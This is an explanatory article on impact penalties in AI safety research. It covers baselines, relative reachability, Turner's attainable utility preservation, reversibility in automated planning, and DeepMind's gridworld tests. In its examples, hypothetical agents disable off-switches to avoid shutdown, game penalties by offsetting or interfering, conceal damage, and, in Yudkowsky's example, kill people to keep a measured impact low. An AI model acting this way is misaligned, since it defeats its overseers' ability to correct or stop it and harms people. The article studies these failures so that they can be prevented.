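# Can a robot undo its own impact? Reversibility, cleanup plans and the cost of restoring the world

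## Side effects, impact penalties and the comparison with doing nothing

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's score by an amount that grows with how much the agent changes the world. AI safety researchers proposed such penalties to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent makes that its task did not require. In this literature, an agent is a program that chooses actions one after another to raise a score its designers have defined. The score may be a reward, given at each step, or a utility, assigned to a whole course of events.

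Under penalties of this kind, an agent able to put the world back as it was might do a great deal in the meantime and still show only a small change at the end. In 2018 a commenter called ofer raised a version of this worry with Alex Turner, then at Oregon State University, who had just proposed a new penalty. The commenter suggested that the agent could build a device that reverses its effects whenever it stops acting. Whether such a device would get past the penalty depends in particular on which quantities the penalty compares, when it compares them, and what alternative course of events it compares them against.

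### From the broken vase to a general penalty

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the example that later papers keep reusing. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room and rewards it only for that. A vase of water stands on the shortest path. Even a robot that is working correctly will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't take the vase into account. An objective that covers one aspect of a room gives every other aspect zero weight, so an agent pursuing it may cause major disruption for even a tiny gain at the task.

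Deducting points for broken vases protects this vase, but the robot could still short out an electrical socket or damage the walls. Amodei and colleagues doubted that a designer could identify and penalise every such disruption. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a suite of small test worlds, likewise argues that writing out all the constraints is laborious and gives brittle results. The list also gets longer as the agent becomes more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes a hypothetical designer who starts with a clause against killing people and then has to add clauses on imprisonment, happiness and perceived liberty.

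One approach to side effects is to penalise change itself. A single penalty might serve many tasks, because very different tasks have similar side effects (a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both leave the furniture standing). People have also already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) therefore treats the penalty as a coarse stand-in for the part of the reward that designers cannot write down. It is coarse because some of the changes it discourages will be neutral or welcome.

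Some tasks do require irreversible changes. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, set beside the vase a robot that cooks an omelette and has to break eggs to do it. A flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette. A penalty weighed against the reward need not. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

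$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $s'_t$ is a baseline (the state with which the agent's actual effects are compared), $d$ measures the deviation between the two, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Walking around the vase takes only a moment, so the penalty for breaking it outweighs the time saved. An omelette requires breaking eggs, so a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. The formula doesn't identify which changes are unnecessary. It penalizes all of them, so separating the necessary from the unnecessary depends heavily on the choice of $\beta$.

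### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent began, $s'_t = s_0$. This baseline causes problems when anything other than the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. If its score also depends on keeping the world as it started, it has a reason to take the sushi off the belt before the diner can eat it. Researchers call this behaviour interference.

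A better baseline is the world as it would have been without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. To give that event a probability above zero, they imagined routing the start-up signal through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Later work instead used a null action, which means doing nothing and has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. The inaction baseline, written $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would have reached if the agent had taken the null action at every step from the beginning. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But the penalty continues for as long as the two worlds differ, which can reward an agent for reversing even the result its designers asked for.

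Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used a third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$. The agent takes its own past as given and compares its latest action with doing nothing at that step. It is therefore penalized once for each effect, when it causes it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the same baseline for much the same reasons.

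Comparing single steps, however, misses delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and two steps later the vase falls off the end and breaks. One step after the agent acts, the vase is whole whether or not the agent put it on the belt. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase, because the baseline now starts from a state in which the vase was already on the belt. The agent can detect such effects with an inaction rollout. It predicts what would follow if it did nothing more, starting once from the state after its action and once from the state after doing nothing, and compares the two predictions. The vase falls only in the first.

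All of this assumes that doing nothing is well defined and harmless. Amodei and colleagues noted that a robot carrying a heavy box does not become passive by suddenly stopping. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI driver that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. The stepwise baseline is especially prone to this problem because it starts doing nothing in the middle of the drive. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna said that toy environments usually come with a null action, while the real world does not. The formulas below all include a null action, so they have the same problem.

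### Measuring the deviation

To compare two worlds, the agent needs a measure of how different they are. Counting physical differences does not work, because every action rearranges particles and the differences compound. Counting only large objects does not help much. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument in which an AI's actions tip the Earth very slightly off balance and shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human being would be trivial by comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The two measures most relevant to undoing instead compare what the agent could still do from each world.

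Relative reachability, due to Krakovna and colleagues, looks at which states the agent can still get to. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. One could simply penalise the agent for making the baseline state hard to reach, by $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, but this measure hits its maximum at the first irreversible act. An agent that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. So relative reachability takes an average over all $n$ possible states, $x_1$ to $x_n$. With $c$ for the current state and $b$ for the baseline state, the measure is

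$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(0,\; R(b; x_i) - R(c; x_i)\big)$$

Each term is the loss in reachability of one state, and gains count as zero. In an example with two vases that nobody can mend, where the agent's own position is ignored and the discount factor is 1, there are four possible arrangements, all reachable while both vases stand. Breaking one vase puts two arrangements out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both leaves only one reachable, for a penalty of 0.75. The second vase adds half as much to the penalty as the first, and by the same arithmetic the tenth would add about 0.001, so the incentive to stop breaking things weakens quickly.

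The discount factor determines how the measure treats repairable damage. If the agent can mend a vase and $\gamma_r = 1$, breaking it incurs no penalty, since every state with an intact vase remains reachable eventually. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, the reachability of a state that was one step away and is now ten steps away falls from 0.9 to about 0.35, so the agent receives a penalty for the delay.

Attainable utility generalises the idea from states to goals. It means how well the agent could achieve a given goal from now on if it pursued that goal. Give each of $G$ goals its own reward function, and write $V_g(s)$ for the best total that goal $g$ allows from state $s$. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues give it, the measure is the average size of the change:

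$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \big|V_g(c) - V_g(b)\big|$$

With one goal per vase ("keep this vase whole"), each breakage adds the same penalty as the last, so the choice of goals matters. The vertical bars mean that this measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues defend this odd-looking choice with a case about shutdown. Suppose an agent predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. Compared with being off, hiding reduces none of its abilities and increases nearly all of them, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. Krakovna objected in a comment to Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout. A button that stops the agent might be a signal from a supervisor or merely an obstacle, and if it is an obstacle, the agent ought to disable it. Penalising every gain gives the wrong answer in that case and may push an agent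 towards needlessly poor solutions. This is a real drawback, but it seems worth accepting for an agent whose goals nobody fully trusts.

### Turner's penalty of 2018

Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It defines impact as change in the ability to achieve goals. Ideally this would mean humanity's ability, but Turner thought that too complicated to formalise and used the agent's own ability as a proxy. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes, the futures AUP protects are therefore the agent's own options.

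The penalty set, the collection of goals whose attainable values enter the penalty, is very large: every computable utility function $u$ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a history of actions and observations. Each function gives 0 if someone has shut the agent down. For each $u$ the agent works out how well it could do over the next $m$ steps after an action $a$. Turner writes this out as one long chain of sums and maxima, which a rule applied step by step can express more briefly:

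$$Q_u(ha) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_u(hao\,a')\Big]$$

Here $h$ is everything that happened before the action, $o$ is the observation that follows it, and $a'$ is the next action. The agent uses its model of the world to average over what it might observe, and assumes that at every later step it will pick the best action for $u$. After the last of the $m$ steps, the agent has no choices left, and the bracket contains the score that $u$ gives to the part of the history that begins with the first action. Turner compares utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars the person could earn within a year.

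The penalty for an action then adds up the changes:

$$\text{Penalty} = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\right]\Big|$$

Simpler goals count for more because the weight $2^{-\ell(u)}$ shrinks as $\ell(u)$, the length of the program that computes $u$, grows. The two histories share a past. In $h_{\text{action}}$ the agent takes the action and then does nothing until the end of its plan, while in $h_{\text{inaction}}$ it does nothing from that step on. This comparison uses the stepwise baseline with a rollout. If the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down, the penalty for crossing compares "open, cross, wait" with "open, wait, wait".

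Turner calls this the long-term penalty because the agent waits before it measures. Some effects fade during the wait, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities. Turner therefore adds an immediate penalty, which measures attainable utilities right after the action, and applies the larger of the two. The agent receives a separate penalty for each action, and no penalty is below zero, so no later action can reduce the total.

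Raw penalties have no natural scale, and Turner supplies one with a paperclip. Imagine a device that, on a signal from the agent, spends a tiny amount of energy to make a single paperclip. The immediate penalty for sending that signal is the ImpactUnit. The designers grant the agent a budget of $N$ such units, and the agent evaluates a plan by

$$u'_A = u_A - \sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}_k}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}}$$

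where $u_A$ is the utility function for its task and $\text{Penalty}_k$ is the charge for the plan's $k$-th action. Since $u_A$ lies between 0 and 1, an action whose scaled penalty exceeds 1 can never beat doing nothing, which costs nothing. An agent might try to inflate the unit so that everything else looked cheap by comparison. To block that, Turner charges 1.01, just over the limit, for any action the agent expects to raise it. The same charge falls on every action except the null action if the unit ever comes out as zero. Designers would start with a small $N$ and raise it slowly until the agent became useful.

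The last component is the epoch, a fixed stretch of time over which the agent plans and its penalties count. Turner suggests something like a hundred years, far longer than anyone wants the agent to plan for. At each step, the agent finds the best plan for the rest of the epoch and carries out its first action. Any plan that involves further action also includes the penalties from earlier in the epoch. Without this rule, an agent whose button press kept failing could keep pressing the button, treating each attempt as the first. The penalties reset when a new epoch begins. One weakness Turner listed is that the long-term penalty covers less of the future as the end of the epoch approaches, so an agent might put off its most consequential acts until then.

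In an example with invented numbers, a factory robot has to deliver a part and could take a shortcut through some open tins of paint. The robot's penalty set contains three goals, each with weight 1/3. We treat the shortcut as a single action and assume that doing nothing leaves the three attainable utilities constant.

| Goal | Robot does nothing | Right after the shortcut | After the shortcut and a wait to the end of the epoch |
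|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the floor clean | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Stack pallets | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Get to the loading dock | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The spill makes the first two goals harder, and the robot ends up nearer the dock, which also adds to the penalty. The immediate penalty is (0.30 + 0.06 + 0.06)/3 = 0.14. During the wait the cleaning staff mop up most of the paint, so the long-term penalty is (0.06 + 0 + 0.06)/3 = 0.04. The larger penalty, 0.14, applies. If making a paperclip has an impact of 0.002 and $N$ is 100, the scaled penalty is 0.14/(100 × 0.002) = 0.7. A delivery worth 1 then has a net value of 0.3, so the shortcut still beats doing nothing, but the robot would prefer a clean detour with an unscaled penalty of 0.04, which has a net value of 0.8. If $N$ is 50, the shortcut's scaled penalty is 1.4, and the robot will never take it.

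In one of Turner's own examples, an agent can stand in any of three squares and believes that a human is 95 per cent likely to try to switch it off. Its penalty set contains one goal per square. Disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities from 0 to 1 in those 95 per cent of cases, so the penalty is 0.95. With an ImpactUnit of 0.5, the scaled penalty is 1.9, which exceeds the budget of one unit, so the agent leaves the switch alone.

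Turner also offered a theorem that an action which changes the agent's ability to achieve its own goal must also change its ability to achieve some other goal, so every useful action incurs some penalty. A reader found the proof unclear but pointed out that one can construct a suitable second goal by hand. Either way, the result is fairly weak, since it shows that a penalty exists but not that it is large, and Turner granted that it does not establish robustness. Another reader doubted that the agent could do anything useful, and remarked that a constant penalty of 1.01 would satisfy nearly all of Turner's criteria. Turner ends the post by saying that he does not claim his approach makes AGI, an AI with general abilities at or above the human level, safe at present.

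### The simpler version of 2019

*Conservative Agency* replaced most of this machinery. The designers supply a finite set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ in place of all computable utilities, and the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

with $\varnothing$ for the null action. The agent's reward is $R(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)/\text{Scale}(s)$. The scale is usually the sum of the values $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$, the agent's total ability if it does nothing, although the penalty of some mild action, like the old paperclip, may serve instead. A single number $\lambda$ takes over from the budget $N$, ordinary discounting of later rewards takes over from the epoch, and the rule of charging the larger of two penalties disappears.

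Turner and colleagues tested this version in five small grid worlds, with auxiliary reward functions drawn at random. An agent that planned nine steps ahead passed all five tests, which included leaving its off-switch alone and not blocking a pallet already in motion. When they changed the penalty to count only losses, the agent disabled the switch. When they used the starting state as the baseline, it also interfered with the pallet. Five random functions were enough instead of the usual thirty, which suggests that abilities to achieve unrelated goals rise and fall together, at least in worlds this small.

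A variant that dropped the wait and compared only single steps failed the off-switch test, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step. With a single auxiliary function that gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 under the single-step comparison and 250 under a comparison with actual shutdown. The planning agents passed because their rollouts preserved the long-term measurement.

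Turner later wrote in a LessWrong review that the 2018 post had not communicated the key insights well. Turner had spent much of the previous year thinking about the post's teaching mistakes and was writing a new sequence, *Reframing Impact*, to fix them. The restated argument, which is much shorter, is that agents with flawed goals do harm mainly by seeking power, so an agent should be penalized for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. The penalty set could then shrink to a single function, which the 2018 post had already listed as a special case. But ofer's objection was to the 2018 formulation, with its immediate and long-term penalties and its epoch.

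## What it means to undo an action

In ofer's objection, a device reverses the agent's effects once the agent stops acting. "Reversing" could mean several results, and these can differ widely. Suppose a robot cuts down a twenty-year-old oak, ten metres tall, in somebody's garden, and starts to undo this ten years later.

The robot could transplant another ten-metre oak to the same spot, which would make the garden look as it did before. But the original oak would have kept growing and might now be fourteen metres tall. Matching the garden as it would have been without the felling would therefore require a bigger tree, or a dead one if disease would have killed the oak in the meantime. The robot could also try to restore the owner's earlier options, such as sitting in the shade, hanging a swing or selling the timber. A fast-growing poplar and a stack of oak planks might do that fairly well,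 though the garden would then match neither its old state nor the one it would have reached. In every case, the owner has still gone ten summers without shade.

Impact penalties differ in the same way. A ten-metre oak lowers a penalty that compares the world with its starting state, while a fourteen-metre oak lowers one that uses the inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the robot had done nothing. A penalty on attainable utilities depends on the options open to the robot. A cleanup that lowers one penalty can therefore leave another almost unchanged.

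### Reversible actions in automated planning

The most exact definitions come from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a given state to a goal. Write $T(s,a)$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,\pi)$ for the result of a whole sequence of actions $\pi$. Following Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, $a$ is reversible in $s$ if some sequence $\pi$ of available actions satisfies

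$$T(T(s,a),\pi) = s$$

and irreversible in $s$ if none does. Their example is a truck that drives from A to B along a one-way road. It cannot go back the way it came, but if other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving round the loop reverses the trip. If no route leads back to A, the trip is irreversible.

Reversibility matters in planning because a reversible action cannot leave the agent in a state from which it can no longer reach its goal. Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, described the task as distinguishing action sequences that can be undone from "committed choices". This can take a lot of computation, since finding a way back is itself a planning problem. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* that it is at least as hard as planning in general when there is no limit on the length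 of the way back. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, also by Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, extends the definition to general action templates, such as loading any package onto any truck. No algorithm can decide every such case if the conditions on the starting state can be arbitrary, but one exists if the set of objects is fixed.

The equation describes a return to the earlier state. In classical planning, this is also the state the world would be in if the agent had not acted, because the model assumes that only the agent changes anything. The two states can differ when things change on their own, as when an oak grows or a conveyor belt moves sushi.

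Reversibility also depends on what the state includes. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, by Daum, Torralba and colleagues, gives the example of a plane that flies from one city to another. Both flights burn fuel, so flying back alone does not undo the trip, but refuelling, flying back and refuelling again restores the original state exactly. This works only because the model does not track the fuel supply on the ground. If the state included a clock, or a fuel depot that nobody refills, no flight would be reversible.

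The same paper defines a looser property, rectifiability, which requires only that the agent can get back to a state at least as good as the original. In this setting, goals and the conditions for acting require facts to be true, never false, so any state that keeps all the old facts is at least as good, even if it adds new ones. For instance, rewinding a film makes "the film is rewound" true, and no action in the model can make it false again, so the agent can't undo the rewinding. But the only other change is that the counter no longer stands at zero, and the agent can reset it. It can then do everything it could do before. Rectifiability is close to recovering options, except that it allows new options without penalty, while Turner's penalty applies to them.

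### What a definition has to fix

Under the planning definition, whether an action can be undone depends on which actions are available, and therefore on who is undoing it. Cloud administrators, for example, work through a fixed set of commands. Daum and colleagues note that many of the administrators' operations involve restarting a server, which may overwrite properties that no available command can restore. An engineer with direct access to the machine might still be able to restore them. Likewise, a robot that carries only a saw can't transplant an oak, but a nursery with a crane can. If an agent builds a cleanup device, the device's ability to undo actions may also differ from the agent's.

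The equation limits neither the time nor the cost of undoing an action, so a trip counts as reversible however long the truck takes to get back to A. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) add a cost limit in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* by asking whether the agent can undo every possible outcome of an action within a budget $k$. In their example, a shopping agent's actions all cost 1, except for returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs 1 to undo. Undoing an order costs 3, because the agent has to cancel it, search for the item again and add it again to get back to a full cart. If the item has already shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling, and the total is 12.

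Those totals assume that everything goes well. The item may sell out before the agent can add it to the cart, and the agent then has to search and try again. Med, Chrpa and colleagues, in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, had already distinguished weak reversibility, where the agent may get back to the earlier state with luck, from strong reversibility, where it is sure to get back as long as repeated attempts eventually succeed. The order is strongly reversible, but its worst-case cost has no upper limit because the item can sell out any number of times.

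Canonaco and colleagues applied their method to 1,871 actions from standard planning problems and found at least a weak way to reverse 900 of them. For 383 of these, they could put an upper limit on the cost of reversal. For another 506, they found a guaranteed way to reverse the action but no upper limit on the cost. They searched only a restricted set of reversal plans, so better ones may exist, and 504 of the 506 actions come from a single problem about air travel. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how common such actions are in general, but they do show that reversal can be guaranteed without a limit on its cost.

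To undo an action, the agent also needs to know what to restore. Eiter, Erdem and Faber point out in *On Reversing Actions* that reversal differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally does not know which state it has to return to. Daum and colleagues discuss a satellite instrument that loses its calibration when it is switched off and on again. To recalibrate it, the agent has to turn the satellite towards a calibration target and then back. The right manoeuvre depends on where the satellite was pointing, which the agent must observe. Sometimes observing after the action is too late. If a robot paints a red wall and a blue wall white, the two walls end up alike, and no procedure that starts from a white wall can restore both. However large its budget, the robot would need a record of the original colours, such as a photograph taken beforehand.

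### Reversal by good descriptive measures

The remaining choice is how exact the restoration has to be. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, imagined a robot that kicks a bucket of water into a pool as it runs past. Refilling the bucket is easy, restoring its exact balance of salts is hard, and recovering the same molecules is impossible. Armstrong concluded that reversibility depends on what people care about. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson tried to set the required precision without referring to human values.

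Hobson first observes that some facts about a physical system stay useful for prediction much longer than others. In a simplified solar system, anyone who knows the positions and velocities of the large bodies can narrow down what the system will look like well into the future. The velocities of some random specks of dust soon become much less useful, and a scrambled code computed from the exact position of every object is useless within a second. Quantities that stay useful for a long time, like the positions and velocities of the large bodies, are good descriptive measures.

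The robot then gets one hour to act and one hour to reverse what it did, and an observer compares the good measures with the values they would have had if the robot had done nothing. Hobson gave no formula, but the proposal amounts to saying that action $a$ is reversible if there is some later action $b$ such that, for every good measure $m$,

$$\big|\,m(w_{a,b}) - m(w_{\varnothing,\varnothing})\,\big| \le \varepsilon_m$$

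Here $w_{a,b}$ is the world after both actions, $w_{\varnothing,\varnothing}$ is the world after two hours of inaction, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the largest difference that still counts as close. The robot only has to be able to carry out $b$, perhaps when a human presses a reverse button.

Hobson tested the idea on two buckets, each refilled with a slightly wrong mix of salts. If somebody is about to tip the water into a swimming pool anyway, no good measure changes and the kick is reversible. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will blow up unless the salts are exactly right, the kick is irreversible, because many good measures include the level of radiation in the atmosphere. Both verdicts are right, even though the two buckets can be physically identical. But if the two hours end before anyone pours the water, the radiation is still normal, and the definition works only if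 the salt balance itself counts as a good measure because it predicts the explosion. Which measures are good therefore depends on what people are going to do with the water.

The felled oak is a harder test, even with the deadline extended to ten years. A fourteen-metre replacement passes on height, shade and water use. Whether a ten-metre one passes depends on $\varepsilon_m$, which Hobson did not specify. Because the comparison is made at the end, the ten summers without shade count only if they had a lasting effect.

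A good measure also depends on how much the agent knows. Someone with little information about a shaken box of sand can track only averages, while someone with more can follow each grain. A better-informed agent therefore faces a stricter test, which seems to be what Hobson wanted. The robot may ignore its chaotic effects on the weather, since it is as likely to prevent a hurricane as to cause one, but it may no longer ignore them once it has worked out exactly how to twitch its elbow to cause a hurricane.

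Hobson also suggested a simpler rule, that the robot should not knowably affect large amounts of energy. This rule permits shuffling an already shuffled pack of cards and forbids causing the hurricane, but it also permits burning the only copy of a will. The longer definition handles the will better, because the will predicts who ends up living in the house. Hobson presented it as a rough sketch and would not have been surprised if nothing like it worked. Armstrong replied that people's ideas of "acceptably similar" don't follow such physical measures.

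### Offsetting, compensating and concealing

A robot that has felled the oak can make the felling count for less, without undoing it, by offsetting, compensating for or concealing it. If the robot's penalty depends on the number of trees in the parish, it can offset the felling by planting an oak in a field five miles away. The number returns to its baseline, but the garden stays bare. The robot can compensate the owner by paying what the tree was worth. The owner may then be just as well off as before, and may even prefer the money, but the tree is still gone. The robot could conceal the felling by pasting the oak back into the council's aerial photographs, which would change only what the council believes about the tree.

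Whether an action undoes an earlier one or only offsets it depends on which effects count. For someone who cares only about how many trees the parish has, the oak in the field is a complete reversal. Designers therefore decide what counts as undoing when they choose which quantities to measure. Measuring more quantities makes offsetting harder, because an action that restores the number of trees usually won't restore the shade in the garden or the view from the kitchen window. With enough varied measures, putting back a similar tree may be the easiest way to satisfy them all.

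An agent can reduce a penalty by hiding damage only if the penalty depends on what the deceived observer sees. Turner's penalty depends on the agent's own predictions of what it could achieve. An agent that sweeps a broken vase under the carpet still predicts that it cannot fill the vase with flowers, so hiding the pieces does not reduce the penalty.

### Two remarks by Turner

In 2018 Turner wrote that under AUP the size of an impact and its irreversibility are the same thing. A year later, in the discussion of the bucket, he wrote that AUP "doesn't care much at all about literal reversibility". The two remarks are compatible if by irreversibility he meant a change in options that is hard to reverse, and by literal reversibility he meant being able to return to the same physical state.

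The connection is easiest to see in the simpler version of AUP from 2019. Take a goal $g$ whose rewards are never negative and depend only on the state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Suppose that from $c$, the state after the action, the agent can reach the baseline state $b$ in $k$ steps. It can then always go back first and pursue the goal from there, so

$$V_g(c) \ge \gamma^k\, V_g(b)$$

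With the discount factor of 0.996 from Turner's experiments, an action that the agent can reverse in ten steps lowers any such attainable utility by at most about 4 per cent. If the agent can also get from $b$ to $c$ quickly, the same reasoning limits the gains. The penalty is therefore small when the agent can move quickly between the two states in both directions.

The converse is false, so literal reversibility matters little. Nobody can put the same molecules back in the bucket, but hardly any goal requires those exact molecules. Michael Cohen, another commenter on Armstrong's post, reasoned that if the contents are useful for a goal, spilling them lowers the attainable utility by roughly the cost of recreating them. Spilling an expensive mixture should then incur a larger penalty than spilling a cheap one, even though neither spill can be undone molecule for molecule. Cohen was very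 unsure whether AUP behaves this way.

An off-switch shows why the agent has to be able to move both from its current state to the baseline and back. An agent that disables the switch may be able to reconnect it a moment later. But if the agent expects a shutdown, the penalty is still large, because in the baseline it is off and can't reach any other state.

The connection is weaker in the 2018 version, because some of its utility functions give a low score to any history in which the agent had to repair something, even if the repair was perfect.

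## When an agent is rewarded for putting things back

An agent that can reverse an effect may have no reason to do so. Under an impact penalty, whether it gains by cleaning up depends largely on the baseline. Some baselines reward an agent for undoing the result its designers wanted, while others give it no credit for cleaning up a mess.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in which a conveyor belt carries a vase towards an edge, where it will fall and break. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt during a 20-step episode. Its designers want it to leave the vase alone after that.

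Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores higher if it puts the vase back after saving it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every step until the vase breaks. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. An agent that saves the vase immediately and leaves it alone ends with 50 − 20 = 30 points. An agent that saves the vase, then puts it back and lets it break by the fifth step, keeps the reward it has already collected and ends with 50 − 5 = 45 points.

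Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting. An earlier account from the Future of Life Institute called it "overcompensation" and attributed it to measures of distance that treat saving a vase and breaking one as equally large changes. The other two baselines avoid the problem. The vase was whole at the start, so under the starting-state baseline the agent gains nothing by breaking it. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs one penalty when it takes the vase off the belt and collects the reward. After that, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so putting it back would incur a new penalty.

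In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the problem, an AI has to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible compared with doing nothing. The cure reduces the number of people who die each year, so the AI kills enough other people to keep the death rate constant. A more detailed measure would not obviously help. If the measure tracked individual patients, the AI could minimize its measured impact with a cure that also killed each patient on the day the cancer would have.

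If designers exempt the consequences of completing a task from the penalty, they also exempt harmful ones. Suppose an AI has to paint cars pink and uses paint made of self-replicating machines. The spread of the machines is a consequence of completing the task, just as longer lives are a consequence of curing cancer. To penalise the spread of the machines but not the longer lives, designers have to judge which consequences are good, and they adopted impact penalties hoping to avoid such judgements.

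### DeepMind's comparison

Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind tested each of the three baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and plain unreachability of the baseline state. They ran the reachability measures with a discount factor of 0.99 and without discounting. For relative reachability and attainable utility, they also compared penalising all changes with penalising only losses.

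The stepwise baseline needs inaction rollouts to catch delayed effects. Turner's versions compare two rollouts at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compared them at every moment, using a weighted average:

$$RV_x(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, V_x(s_{t+k})$$

Here $s_{t+k}$ is the state $k$ steps into the rollout, and $V_x$ is one of the values the penalty tracks, such as the reachability of a particular state. The penalty depends on how much $RV_x$ after the action differs from $RV_x$ after doing nothing. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a lasting loss that begins two steps into the rollout counts for about 98 per cent as much as an immediate one, and a lasting loss that begins after 100 steps counts for about 37 per cent.

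The agent learned by tabular Q-learning. It kept a table of estimated long-run scores for each action in each state and corrected the estimates by trial and error. It trained for 10,000 episodes, acting at random less and less over the first 9,000 and then always taking the action with the highest estimate. Krakovna and colleagues then gave it a score that it never observed, with 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the failure the test was meant to catch. They averaged the results over 20 runs.

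In the vase world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, since it had no reason to touch the vase again. With the inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the score was 0, so the penalty had caused the damage. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that gave the best score, so none of the eight prevented offsetting. Once the agent has its reward, only the penalty still affects its score, so even a tiny penalty is enough to determine what it does next.

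The starting-state baseline did similar harm in the sushi restaurant. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, while agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 because they took the dish off the belt. The unreachability penalty did not cause this, but only because the starting state could not be reached whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and had no influence on the agent's choices.

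A third world contained a box in the agent's way. The agent could push it sideways, or take a slightly shorter route and push it into a corner, from which it could never move it again. In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, every combination failed at least one test:

| Measure, with the inaction baseline | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the saved vase | Keeps the box out of the corner | Leaves the off-switch |
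|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | yes | no | no | yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, discounted, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |
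| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all changes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Under undiscounted relative reachability, the agent leaves the saved vase alone if the penalty covers only losses. It could still put the vase back and let it break, so saving it makes no state unreachable and there is no penalty to offset. With discounting, the states with a broken vase are a few steps further away, and even this small loss causes offsetting. If gains count too, the extra states that a whole vase makes reachable add to the penalty. But the agent needs a penalty on gains to leave its off-switch alone, so protecting the switch this way brings back offsetting.

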